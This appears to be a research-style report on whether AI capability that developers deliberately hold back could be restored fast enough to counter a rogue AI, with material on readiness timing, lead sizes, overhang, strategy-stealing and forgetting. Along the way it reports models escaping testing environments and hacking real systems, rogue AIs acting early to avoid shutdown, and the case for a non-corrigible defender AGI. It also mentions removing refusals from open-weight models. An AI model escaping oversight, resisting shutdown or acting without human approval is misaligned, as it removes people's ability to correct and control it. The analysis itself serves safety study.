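# Whether AI capability decays when it is deliberately left unused, and how ready restrained developers would be

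## What counts as unused AI capability and what readiness requires

AI developers do not let people use everything their systems could do. They train chatbots to refuse certain requests, limit who may use their strongest models, keep some subjects out of the training data and sometimes put off building the next model. They do most of this to prevent misuse and accidents. But this restraint may have a drawback, since a developer that has held an ability back might one day want it quickly.

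Suppose a careful company keeps its AI model from attacking computer networks. A dangerous AI from a less careful developer starts spreading through those networks, and the company lifts its restriction so that its own model can hunt down the intruder. The company might have a working defence by the evening. Or the model might have learned how such attacks work, but the company has no way into the affected networks and no staff who have ever run the model there. Or the company might have nothing to use, because nobody ever trained the model in the skill.

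Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argues for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but he also writes that AI systems "pointed in the right direction" will probably be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. These positions are consistent only if the slower developer still has those tools when it needs them. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the related question of whether people must keep building ever more powerful AI in case a rogue system is hiding somewhere, or may stop at some point.

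A *restrained incumbent* is a developer, or an aligned AI system (one that acts as its makers intend), that is ahead of later rivals and deliberately leaves some capability unused or unbuilt. *Latent capability* is whatever a system could do if its restrictions were lifted, with little or no new training. It becomes a *latent reserve* when its holder counts on using it in an emergency. A developer can come to count on this reserve without ever having checked that it exists.

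### Where a model's abilities come from

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple units whose connections each have a numerical strength, or weight. Training sets the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers begin with pretraining, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run the model through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is unpolished. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train it on selected examples from a chosen field. In reinforcement learning, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a scoring rule grades them, and an update makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. Last, developers connect the model to software that is separate from the weights: web access, a memory, filters that block harmful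 requests and answers, and the "scaffolding" that lets it plan and carry out long jobs.

Unlike a pianist's skill, which fades without practice, a model's weights stay the same if nobody touches them, even for two years. Telling a chatbot that it did well does not change it either; Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* likens a model's knowledge to a snapshot of its current weights. Some experiments have a model edit its own weights, but in the one The Rio Times covered in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the researchers had set up an editing session for that purpose. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at the company, says "If it worked yesterday, it should work today," and treats this consistency as the basis of trust in current systems.

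Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026, but paying subscribers can still use it, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to store weights for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a low-cost step, but said it retires models because the cost and complexity of public access grow roughly in line with the number of models it serves. The promise covers models that Anthropic released publicly or deployed for significant internal use. Its wording would not cover a model that Anthropic trained and then shelved, which is one natural form for a latent reserve.

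### Five depths of restraint

How much survives depends on where the developer applied the restraint.

Refusals and filters on a finished model are the shallowest way to leave a capability unused. A filter is a separate program that doesn't change the model. Refusals are trained into the weights, so removing them takes some further training or a copy of the model from before the refusal training, but the underlying skill is usually still there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. This would not work if the model lacked the skill.

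Restricted access changes only who may use a model, leaving the model and its tools intact. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic stopped general release of its new advanced models. Only people with access keep learning what such a model can do, and they may not include the staff of the hospital or power company that later needs defending.

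Leaving a skill out of training is a deeper form of restraint. A developer can do this by *data filtering*, which means removing material on a subject from the training data so that the model does not learn it, or by never running reinforcement learning on the task. The developer still has its computers, its staff and a model with general abilities. It is harder to say whether any of the particular skill remains. That depends on whether recovering the skill would take only *elicitation*, which means bringing out an ability the model already has through prompting, tools or brief training, or would mean creating an ability that was never there. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates the two by whether the behaviour was already accessible, so training that only makes such behaviour more reliable counts as elicitation.

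One way to test whether a capability is latent is to let the model try many times. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward. Given 64 tries at each problem, the earlier version solved all 29, though a single try succeeded only about 24% of the time. The capability was already latent, and training mainly made it reliable. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), by contrast, a model solved none of a family of puzzles in 128 tries each, and staged reinforcement learning then raised its success rate to 100%. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that there is no general answer to whether reinforcement learning adds skills or amplifies them, because it depends on whether the starting model ever reaches a full solution and whether it has the component skills.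 In Qu's tests on three small models, mastery of the component skills did not guarantee that training could teach the combination. So knowing that a developer never trained a model for a skill is not enough to tell whether adding it would take an afternoon or months.

Capability can also go unused because nobody has built the tools and infrastructure it needs. The weights may hold everything the task requires, while the model has no secure connection to the systems it should protect, no scaffolding for long operations and too few chips to run at scale. A test of the model's knowledge would not reveal these gaps.

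Slowing or pausing development is the deepest form of restraint because there may be no finished model to unlock. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), called for slower growth in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. According to Scripps News, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January and will wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models. A developer that pauses still has its older models, chips and engineers, and can put them to other uses. Anthropic is using the extra weeks to move technical staff to security and alignment work and to set up computing systems that better protect weights against theft. That could leave it better prepared for some emergencies, even with a weaker model.

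### Atrophy, non-acquisition and obsolescence

If someone says that a restrained developer's abilities will "decay", the claim could be any of three things.

*Atrophy* is the loss of an ability through lack of use. In *Ready or Not* (2026), Benjamin Hull, a retired Marine reserve officer who later managed readiness reporting at the Pentagon, describes returning to the Marines after five years away. He calls getting back to the expected standard "a difficult journey both physically and mentally". Frozen model weights do not atrophy as people and teams do. The closest equivalent is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses earlier abilities because developers train it on new data. Disuse contributes only indirectly, when a developer keeps updating a model without rehearsing the skill it has set aside.

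*Non-acquisition* is the absence of an ability that nobody trained, built or practised. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a clean case using very small models in a puzzle world. A key usually opens a chest, but after it has failed twice, the better choice is to try the other tool. The researchers controlled how often the models saw that switch in their original training. Where it appeared in 1 of 232 such decisions or fewer, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs learned it, because the models hardly ever tried the switch and so were rarely rewarded for it. Reinforcement learning even reduced the already small chance that they would try it by between a quarter and a half. At the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch when given four to eight times the training budget. These are toy models, and the numbers will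 not carry over to large ones, but the mechanism is general enough to matter. The rarer a skill is at the start, the more time and computing power it takes to bring it out.

*Obsolescence* is when an ability stays the same while rivals improve or the task changes. Anthropic's model Mythos did not get worse while the company held it back from February to June 2026. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a later post in which Amodei wrote that holding Mythos back probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

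Atrophy, missing skills and obsolescence need largely different remedies. Practice prevents atrophy in a team but can't supply a skill the team never had, whereas training can. Neither helps for long against obsolescence unless the developer also keeps pace with whoever it might have to face, which some forms of restraint rule out. People who call all three problems "decay" therefore tend to propose the remedy for one as a remedy for another. The word also suggests a slow, steady decline, even though a tool that was never built has been missing from the start.

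### What readiness consists of

Military planners have argued for decades over the word "readiness". The Congressional Research Service's *Defining Readiness* found that differing uses of the term clouded the debate over whether the US armed forces were in a readiness crisis. Hull reports that Pentagon discussions inevitably return to three questions from the political scientist Richard Betts: ready for what, with what, and when? The same questions apply to an AI developer. Here, *readiness* means the ability to perform a given task at a given scale within a given time of being ordered to do so. A statement that a developer "has" defensive AI cannot be tested unless it specifies the task, the scale and the time.

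Readiness depends partly on scale. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Military Readiness* distinguishes operational readiness, whether a unit can do its job, from structural readiness, which concerns the size and make-up of the whole force. A model that repairs one company's network in a trial has shown something like operational readiness. Repairing ten thousand networks in the same week requires *surge capacity*, the ability to raise output quickly far above the normal level. For that, the developer needs chips that are on standby or doing work it can interrupt.

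Hull's basic measures of a unit are its personnel, equipment and training. For an AI developer, the useful categories are model skill, complements and operational experience.

Model skill is what the weights can do. *Complements* are the tools, computing infrastructure, procedures, permissions and trained people without which that skill has no effect. In the 1991 Gulf War, Hull's company received armoured vehicles from war reserves without the proper radios. The Marines taped older, larger radios into racks made for newer ones. The company accomplished its missions, so a missing complement does not always prevent success, but a radio is simple to improvise, unlike legal authority to enter another organisation's network.

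Operational experience is what people and systems learn only by doing the work. A deployed model doesn't pick this up by itself because its weights stay fixed. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), one of several attempts to change that, compares the condition to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories, and notes that whatever a model picks up within a session is lost when the session ends. Developers can store the lessons elsewhere. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), researchers paired a frozen model with an outside memory that turned each finished banking task into written rules. Feedback on only whether a task had succeeded raised the success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. The baseline system could already look things up in the complete policy manual, but it had no record of how earlier cases had gone. Even a strong model accumulates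 no such record if its developer never puts it to work.

### Restoration time and warning time

*Restoration time* runs from the lifting of a restriction to effective performance. *Warning time* runs from the moment someone recognises a threat to the last moment at which a response still works. Between recognition and the order to lift the restriction there is usually a delay as well, while people argue about whether the threat is real. Write D for that delay, R for restoration time and W for warning time. A latent reserve is of use only if

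D + R ≤ W.

If a threat leaves ten days and the developer spends four deciding, six remain to act. That is enough time to turn off a filter, but not for a new pretraining run, which takes weeks or months, however good the resulting model. Many cases in between depend on the slowest step. Because some steps can run in parallel, R is the length of the longest chain of steps that must happen in order, not the sum of all steps. If retraining takes two days and can be done while waiting three weeks for permission from the network's owners, faster retraining doesn't shorten R.

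D could be long. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds in the industry's published safety frameworks for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also found that detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little outside checking. Late detection shortens W before anyone has made a decision.

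A developer can shorten R by keeping teams, tools and chips on standby, but this costs money. *Just in Case Just in Time* (2023), an Army War College paper, describes managing military readiness as a continuing tension between having forces on hand in case of a crisis and producing them as the crisis arrives, and accepts that not every unit can always be ready. Hull makes the same point about nations, which cannot afford to be fully prepared for every threat at all times. A restrained incumbent faces a further difficulty, because some of the standby work, such as building the tools or rehearsing the attack it means to stop, may be what it chose not to do.

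Five kinds of evidence bear on whether such a reserve would work. Strategic argument can establish what conditions a reserve has to meet, but not whether any developer meets them. Experiments on models can show what training erases, leaves out or brings back, but they don't cover the people and institutions around the model. The 2026 record of restricted AI systems covers models, people and institutions under real commercial pressure, though it is short. Military and industrial reserves have decades of history, but it concerns people and machines, which atrophy in ways that model weights do not. An exercise can measure restoration time, at least for the crisis its designers thought of.

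## The strategic argument for and against relying on unused capability

Many people who work on AI safety hope that aligned AI systems, which act as intended, can keep dangerous ones in check. The computer scientist Boaz Barak holds a version of this view, according to *Being Against Handoverism*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's AI blog. Barak wants people to stay in control by monitoring AI closely. He also wants aligned systems to stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to keep the misaligned ones below the level at which they could endanger the world. Mowshowitz objects that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak does not know how to set.

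Barak's plan needs aligned systems to be ahead. A latent reserve needs more than that, because its holder has put part of its ability aside and expects to get it back. The reserve argument has five premises:

1. The restrained incumbent is ahead of whatever it may have to stop.
2. The capability it has set aside stays latent, so that little or no new training would bring it back.
3. Someone notices the threat while a response would still work.
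4. The developer can lift its limits in the time that remains.
5. The restored capability is enough to deal with the threat.

If all five premises are true, a developer can hold back without leaving the world undefended, but the argument needs every one of them. For illustration, if each has an 80% chance of being true given that the ones before it are true, the whole argument succeeds about 33% of the time. That figure is a little too low, since a reserve that fails to stop a rogue AI might still limit the damage. Even so, a developer's confidence in its lead addresses only one of the five premises.

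### How large the lead is and how fast it shrinks

Amodei estimates that US frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger, especially if the fear is that China would push the frontier a long way by itself.

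But a rogue system could also come from outside the frontier laboratories. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and train it to stop refusing requests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The laboratories' lead could be larger if stronger models they have not released are counted. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three such models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026.

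A lead can be measured in performance and cost as well as in months. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* covers tests in which the evaluation company Vals had models try to break into simulated company networks. An OpenAI model with restricted access met about 81% of the goals, and an open DeepSeek model met 73%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the attacker had to go through one company's network to reach another's. There, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek met 21. But an attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 or $3, while one with the OpenAI model cost $17 to $46, so an attacker could make at least five attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with the OpenAI model.

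How quickly would a lead like this disappear if its holder stood still? The evaluator METR tracks the *time horizon* of AI models, meaning the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need for it, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If one system stays frozen for t months while the frontier keeps to this trend, the frontier's time horizon grows relative to the frozen system's by a factor of

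2^(t/3.6).

Over six months, this comes to a factor of about 3.2. A system that could handle eight-hour tasks when its developer froze it can still handle them, but the newest systems now manage tasks of about 25 hours, so the frozen system has fallen behind without losing any ability.

The doubling time is fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. At that margin, time horizons would grow by a factor of roughly 2.9 to 3.6 in six months. The time horizons themselves are much less certain, since a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

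A developer with a lead can freeze development for a time before a rival catches up. If it starts L months ahead of a rival that keeps up the same pace, then after a freeze of t months it is L − t months ahead. With the lead of six to seven months that Barry found in cybersecurity, a six-month freeze leaves the developer between zero and one month ahead. With a lead of only three months, the same freeze would leave it three months behind, a factor of about 1.8 in task length. A developer that withholds its models from the public but keeps improving them internally does not lose its lead this way.

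These factors should not be read as measures of power. Time horizons do not even measure difficulty evenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR's original tasks involved no rival agents, put few limits on resources and rarely punished mistakes. A contest with a rogue AI would involve an opponent, and some mistakes would be permanent.

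METR has since added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark also overstates progress in real work. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

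OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports fast but uneven improvement. Agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Putting a shelved model to work on a huge scale would require a lot of that code. So agents' time horizon could become several times longer without making a reserve much easier to restore.

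The factor of 3.2 is best taken as a rough guide to how fast a frozen system goes out of date on tasks that a computer can check. It does not show who would win, because a defender might only need to get some servers switched off, and a six-month-old model may do that well enough.

### What restraint costs as time passes

The *alignment tax* is the speed, ability or money that a developer gives up to make its AI safe. The reserve argument depends on careful developers having a lead, which they can hope to keep if the tax falls over time but will tend to lose if it rises.

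There are reasons to expect the careful developer's disadvantage to shrink. Some safety work, such as fixing a particular vulnerability, needs doing only once. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Amodei also expects other companies to adopt safety techniques once someone has published them, partly because good practices attract recruits. Rivals would then put similar effort into safety.

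On the other side, a developer that waits gives up more progress as research speeds up. The Indian Express reports that METR found scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, a developer that sits idle for two weeks forgoes almost as much progress as it would have in four weeks under the old trend. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

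A developer loses especially much when it keeps its best models from its own researchers. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. Anthropic has accepted some of this loss. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as writing that the company delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

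Much depends on whether the setback happens once or recurs. Amodei called the six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run "very substantial". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the calendar delay. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

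A waiting period that applies to every new model would delay automation much more than the postponed training run, because it holds up one generation of models after another. Lifland projects that if Anthropic applied its 14-day wait before research use to every new model during the period of rapid AI progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. In his projections, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians from wide distributions.

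A simple comparison shows how the two kinds of cost diverge. Take a one-off delay of six weeks at face value, as if all progress had stopped. On METR's trend it leaves a developer behind by a factor of 1.3 in task length, and the factor stays at 1.3 from then on. Now suppose instead that safety work permanently lengthens a developer's doubling time from 3.6 months to 4.5, an invented figure. After t months the developer is behind by a factor of

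2^(t/3.6 − t/4.5),

which is about 1.6 after a year and 2.5 after two. The permanent slowdown overtakes the one-off delay after about seven months.

An incumbent that plans to stay restrained for years therefore has a strong interest in making its rivals bear the same recurring costs. A legal waiting period could do this within the United States. Lifland doubts that domestic rules would be enough, because getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown and the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

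The premise that the unused capability already exists can also easily fail. In the case of the postponed training run, an emergency order could not release the model because it would not have been trained yet.

### The overhang argument

Yet a developer that pauses can resume ahead of where it stopped, because more chips arrive and researchers find better methods in the meantime. The next training run after the limit is lifted can use all of these, so capability may jump suddenly. People in the field call this accumulated potential an *overhang*. It is a good explanation for why a six-week delay in pretraining might set progress back by only a few days, since all other research continues during the delay that Lifland's group modelled.

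Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. If a developer's purchases follow that trend through a six-month pause, it will be adding capacity about 1.6 times as fast at the end as at the start, and it will also have everything added in between. Better methods may matter at least as much as more capacity. METR was confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from a faster increase in training compute, so a good part of progress must come from elsewhere. Some work on methods can continue while large training runs are on hold.

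Overhang can also help a locked model. Its weights stay the same, but while it is in storage, engineers may build better tools for it and find better ways to prompt it, so it could come out more useful than it went in.

The overhang argument is a serious reply to the assumption that time spent waiting is simply lost, but it has limits as a defence of reserves. A developer must still turn chips and research ideas into a new frontier model, which it can do quickly enough to catch up with a competitor over a year, but not to stop a threat that leaves only days. Unrestrained rivals have also had access to new chips and published methods during the pause, and have already used them in training. The jump may therefore bring a restrained developer level again without restoring its lead. A developer that has stopped doing large training runs misses the lessons that only come from them.

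The jump is also dangerous because a developer that lifts a limit in a crisis would be relying on a model much stronger than any it had tested, when it had the least time for testing. For this reason, people also use overhang as an argument against pausing.

Nobody has yet measured an overhang by watching a frontier developer stop for a long time and start again. Lifland's estimate of two to three days comes from a model of one short delay in one part of the work. A two-year halt to all research may not be as easy to make up.

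### Time to notice and time to restore

The reserve argument also depends on warning, and there is some reason to hope that the first dangerous systems will reveal themselves early. The essay *ai offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that a rogue AI which expects its developer to shut it down may gamble on a small chance of success. Others might act early because they overestimate themselves or want something well short of taking over the world. The essay cites philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model due for replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance.

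Events in 2026 partly fit this picture. Johnson reports that over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies turned out to have escaped internal testing environments, and some hacked into real systems in pursuit of an objective. People found out, and civilisation survived. But early incidents involving weaker systems show only that trouble is possible. They don't guarantee that anyone will notice the next system in time, and a more capable one may wait before acting.

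Warning time is sometimes inherently short. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study fixes to the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users and work out the flaws behind them. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. Against an attacker with this ability, defenders have only the time between when a fix becomes visible and when users install it.

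Whether a reserve could be ready in time is partly a matter of arithmetic. As before, D is the time spent deciding, R the restoration time and W the warning time, and the reserve is of use only if D + R ≤ W. Suppose restoration has steps lasting r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₙ. If each step must wait for the one before,

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ.

If all of them can run at once,

R = max(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ).

Real cases usually mix the two. The table works through two of them, with the same ten-day warning. Every number in it is invented.

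| Days needed (invented) | Finished model, locked | Skill never trained |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to act | 2 | 2 |
| Getting legal permission to enter networks | 3 | 3 |
| Connecting to the networks, once permission arrives | 2 | 2 |
| Readying chips to run the model at scale | 1 | 1 |
| Preparing the model | 2 | 22 |
| Total if every step waits for the last | 10 | 30 |
| Total if steps overlap where they can | 7 | 24 |
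| Warning time | 10 | 10 |

In the first case the developer only has to remove the model's refusals and check the result. Permission and connection together take five days, and the remaining work can be done during that time. The decision takes another two days, so the response starts on day seven, with three days to spare. If nobody had planned the work and the steps happened one after another, the response would start on day ten, with no time left for mishaps.

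In the second case, the developer needs seven days to build practice tasks, twelve to train the model and three to test it, and so finishes two weeks too late. Doubling the chips might halve the training time, but the preparation would still take 16 days. Experiments can measure how much training a missing skill takes, and the amount varies a great deal with how the developer kept the skill out.

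Different preparations help in the two cases. If the network owners had given permission in advance, the locked model could start on day four instead of day seven, but the developer with the untrained model would still need 24 days.

No one knows the warning time beforehand, so a few extra days of delay can matter even when they seem acceptable. Suppose the warning time, W, is equally likely to be anything from zero to 20 days. A seven-day response then arrives in time in 65% of cases, and a four-day response in 80%. The threat may also grow in the meantime, in which case a later response has to be larger. If a rogue AI doubles its number of copies every two days, there are about 11 times as many on day seven as at the start, but only four times as many on day four.

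The decision itself could easily take longer than two days. Developers usually restrict a model for a reason, and that reason does not go away in an emergency. According to Johnson, Anthropic paused general releases because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough. Releasing such a model widely in a crisis would mean accepting the danger that the pause was meant to avoid. Giving it only to chosen defenders would reduce that danger, but someone would have to choose them, and they would have to be able to use it.

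### Whether the restored capability would be enough

Even if the reserve is ready on time, it has to work against an opponent that may be willing to do things the defenders won't. The best-known treatment of this problem is the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption*. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later.

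The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In symmetrical two-player games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player cannot have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Christiano applies the idea to shares of resources. If people with aligned AI control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%, the people can divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the unaligned AI. If every group copies that AI's strategy equally well, the people should end up with about 99% of the influence.

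This idea supports the reserve argument because it suggests that defenders need only more resources than the rogue AI and the ability to do what it does. But Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The one he considers most important is that people might be able to build smart AI without being able to align it, which would leave them with no trustworthy system to copy the rogue AI's strategy.

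Several of the other failures come from people's vulnerability. Humans need food, air and a habitable planet, so an AI that needs none of these can threaten them with an engineered plague, and they cannot return the threat. An enemy can also try to manipulate the person whose wishes an AI serves. A small faction might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything, and the majority cannot do the same because it would be threatening its own property. Reckless actors can also take risks that careful ones will not.

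Christiano also considers how groups pursue what they want. AIs with simple, explicit values may find it easier to cooperate than people do. People spend much of what they have on living now, while an AI might invest everything in the future. If an AI starts with 1% of resources and people devote only a tenth of theirs to long-term influence, the AI could end up with nearly 10% of long-term influence. Values can drift from one generation to the next, institutions can develop aims of their own, and it is easier to convince people of some ideas than others. The last item is stranger and concerns civilisations inside computer simulations.

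Christiano rates several of these problems as fairly minor and treats the assumption as a plausible default, useful for finding out where it fails. It fails rather easily for capability held in reserve. The game-theory argument works because the first player uses the extra move, whereas a restrained incumbent has deliberately left some of its capability unused. Copying a strategy also requires knowing what the opponent is doing and having time to do the same. Having 99% of the world's chips does not help much in the short term if they are all running other work and nobody has permission to redirect them.

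Christiano does not seem to take much comfort from the assumption now. *Quickly, There's No Time*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress, said an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is more pessimistic about defence in general. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he argues that good artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AIs with broad abilities at or above the human level, would often fail to stop bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust even a good AGI enough to let it act. In some cases, he argues, the only adequate defence is to prevent anyone from building the dangerous system.

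Trust is the hardest of these problems for a restrained incumbent. Most developers want an aligned AI that obeys the law and is *corrigible*, meaning that it accepts correction and waits for approval when its actions could have serious effects. If a rogue AI breaks into a hospital's computers to hide, an AI of this kind must ask the hospital before it follows. One of the few approaches that Byrnes thinks might work is a friendly AGI that is not corrigible and defends people without waiting for their approval. That would nearly eliminate the delay. But people could no longer be sure of restraining the AGI, so a developer would gain a faster response by giving up the control that restraint was supposed to preserve.

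The opposing argument is that defenders don't have to match the attacker. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes it in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a forecast in which superhuman AI soon overwhelms humanity. He argues that if the strongest AI could turn the world's forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by the same year. This is a reasonable objection to the view that a small disadvantage must be fatal, because an air filter that stops a virus works even if the virus's designer was cleverer than the filter's.

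Christiano and Byrnes describe failures that could defeat even an AI that had been in daily use right up to the crisis. Their arguments bear on whether a restored capability would be enough, and leave open whether it would have faded while unused. Buterin's argument does not depend on a reserve. His defences work because people install them before the attack, with AI that is already in use. If a developer waits for the emergency before it lets its AI design the filters, someone still has to manufacture them and fit them in every building within the warning time.

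## Experiments on skills that models learned and then stopped using

A frozen model keeps its skills, but developers continue to update the models they use. To test how updates affect an unused skill, researchers can teach a model the skill, train it on something else and check how much of the skill remains. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that every new round of training can weaken what a model learned in earlier rounds.

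### How learning one task damages another

A neural network has no separate compartment for each skill. The same weights contribute to arithmetic, French and legal drafting, so a change that helps with one can affect the others. At each training step, software measures the model's error on some examples, called the *loss*, and computes the *gradient*, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. If θ stands for all the weights, η for the step size and L_new for the loss on the new task, one step gives the weights

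θ′ = θ − η ∇L_new(θ).

The old task does not appear in this formula. To a first approximation, the step changes the loss on the old task by

L_old(θ′) − L_old(θ) ≈ −η ∇L_old(θ) · ∇L_new(θ).

The old skill improves along with the new one when the two gradients point in similar directions, gets worse when they point in opposite directions, and hardly changes when they are at right angles. Disuse matters because later training doesn't correct the damage if its data contains no examples of the old task.

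*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in a model with only 2 million parameters. The model learned to add numbers, then reverse their digits, then sort them, then do a variant of addition. As it learned each task, it completely lost the earlier ones.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, ran a more realistic version with an 8-billion-parameter model. They trained it in four stages: competition mathematics, answering questions with a search tool, serving an online shop's customers with up to fifteen tools, and following detailed instructions. After each stage they tested all four skills, with these scores out of 100:

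| Latest training stage | Mathematics | Search | Online shop | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| Online shop | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

The model kept almost all its skill in mathematics through the search stage, but the shop stage then wiped out all its gains in mathematics. Its skill at search collapsed in the first stage that did not use it. How much of a skill remains therefore depends much more on what the developer trained in the meantime than on how long the skill went unused.

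The damage was also uneven within a single answer. Wang and colleagues had later versions of the model score text that the mathematics-trained version had written. The later versions almost always agreed with it where it had been nearly certain of the next word, and disagreed mostly at the few points where it had been unsure. In work with tools, those points are often decisions, such as which search to try next, so a model could keep producing fluent, well-formed work in a field it learned earlier while making worse choices.

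### How much ordinary post-training erodes

Learning four very different tasks in a row is a harsh test of whether a model forgets. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) tested almost 30 models that developers had released, comparing each before and after some form of post-training (any training that follows pretraining) on 12 sets of multiple-choice questions. They found much less forgetting than the earlier literature suggests.

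An average score can conceal forgetting, because a model that forgets one fact and learns another gets the same result. Harmon and colleagues therefore counted the individual questions that a model answered correctly before the training and wrongly afterward. Some of the earlier correct answers must have been lucky guesses. If each question has k options, and the model gets a share a right before and b right after, the share of questions that should change from right to wrong by luck alone is

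(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b).

Suppose a model's accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and its answers to 12% of the questions change from right to wrong. Luck accounts for 2% (0.2/3 × 0.3), so the model has forgotten the answers to about 10% of the questions.

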